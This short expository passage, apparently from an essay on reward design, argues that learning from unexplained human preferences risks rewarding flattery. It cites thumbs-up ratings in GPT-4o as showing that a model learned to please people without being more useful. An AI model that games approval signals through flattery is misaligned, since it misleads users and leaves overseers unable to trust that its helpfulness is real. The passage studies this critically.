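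This is the most direct attempt to reduce tunnel vision without listing every dimension. But the unexplained part of a preference can include a liking for flattery as well as clarity. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o showed that a model can learn to please people without being more useful to them, so the remedy could introduce a new form of measure fixation.
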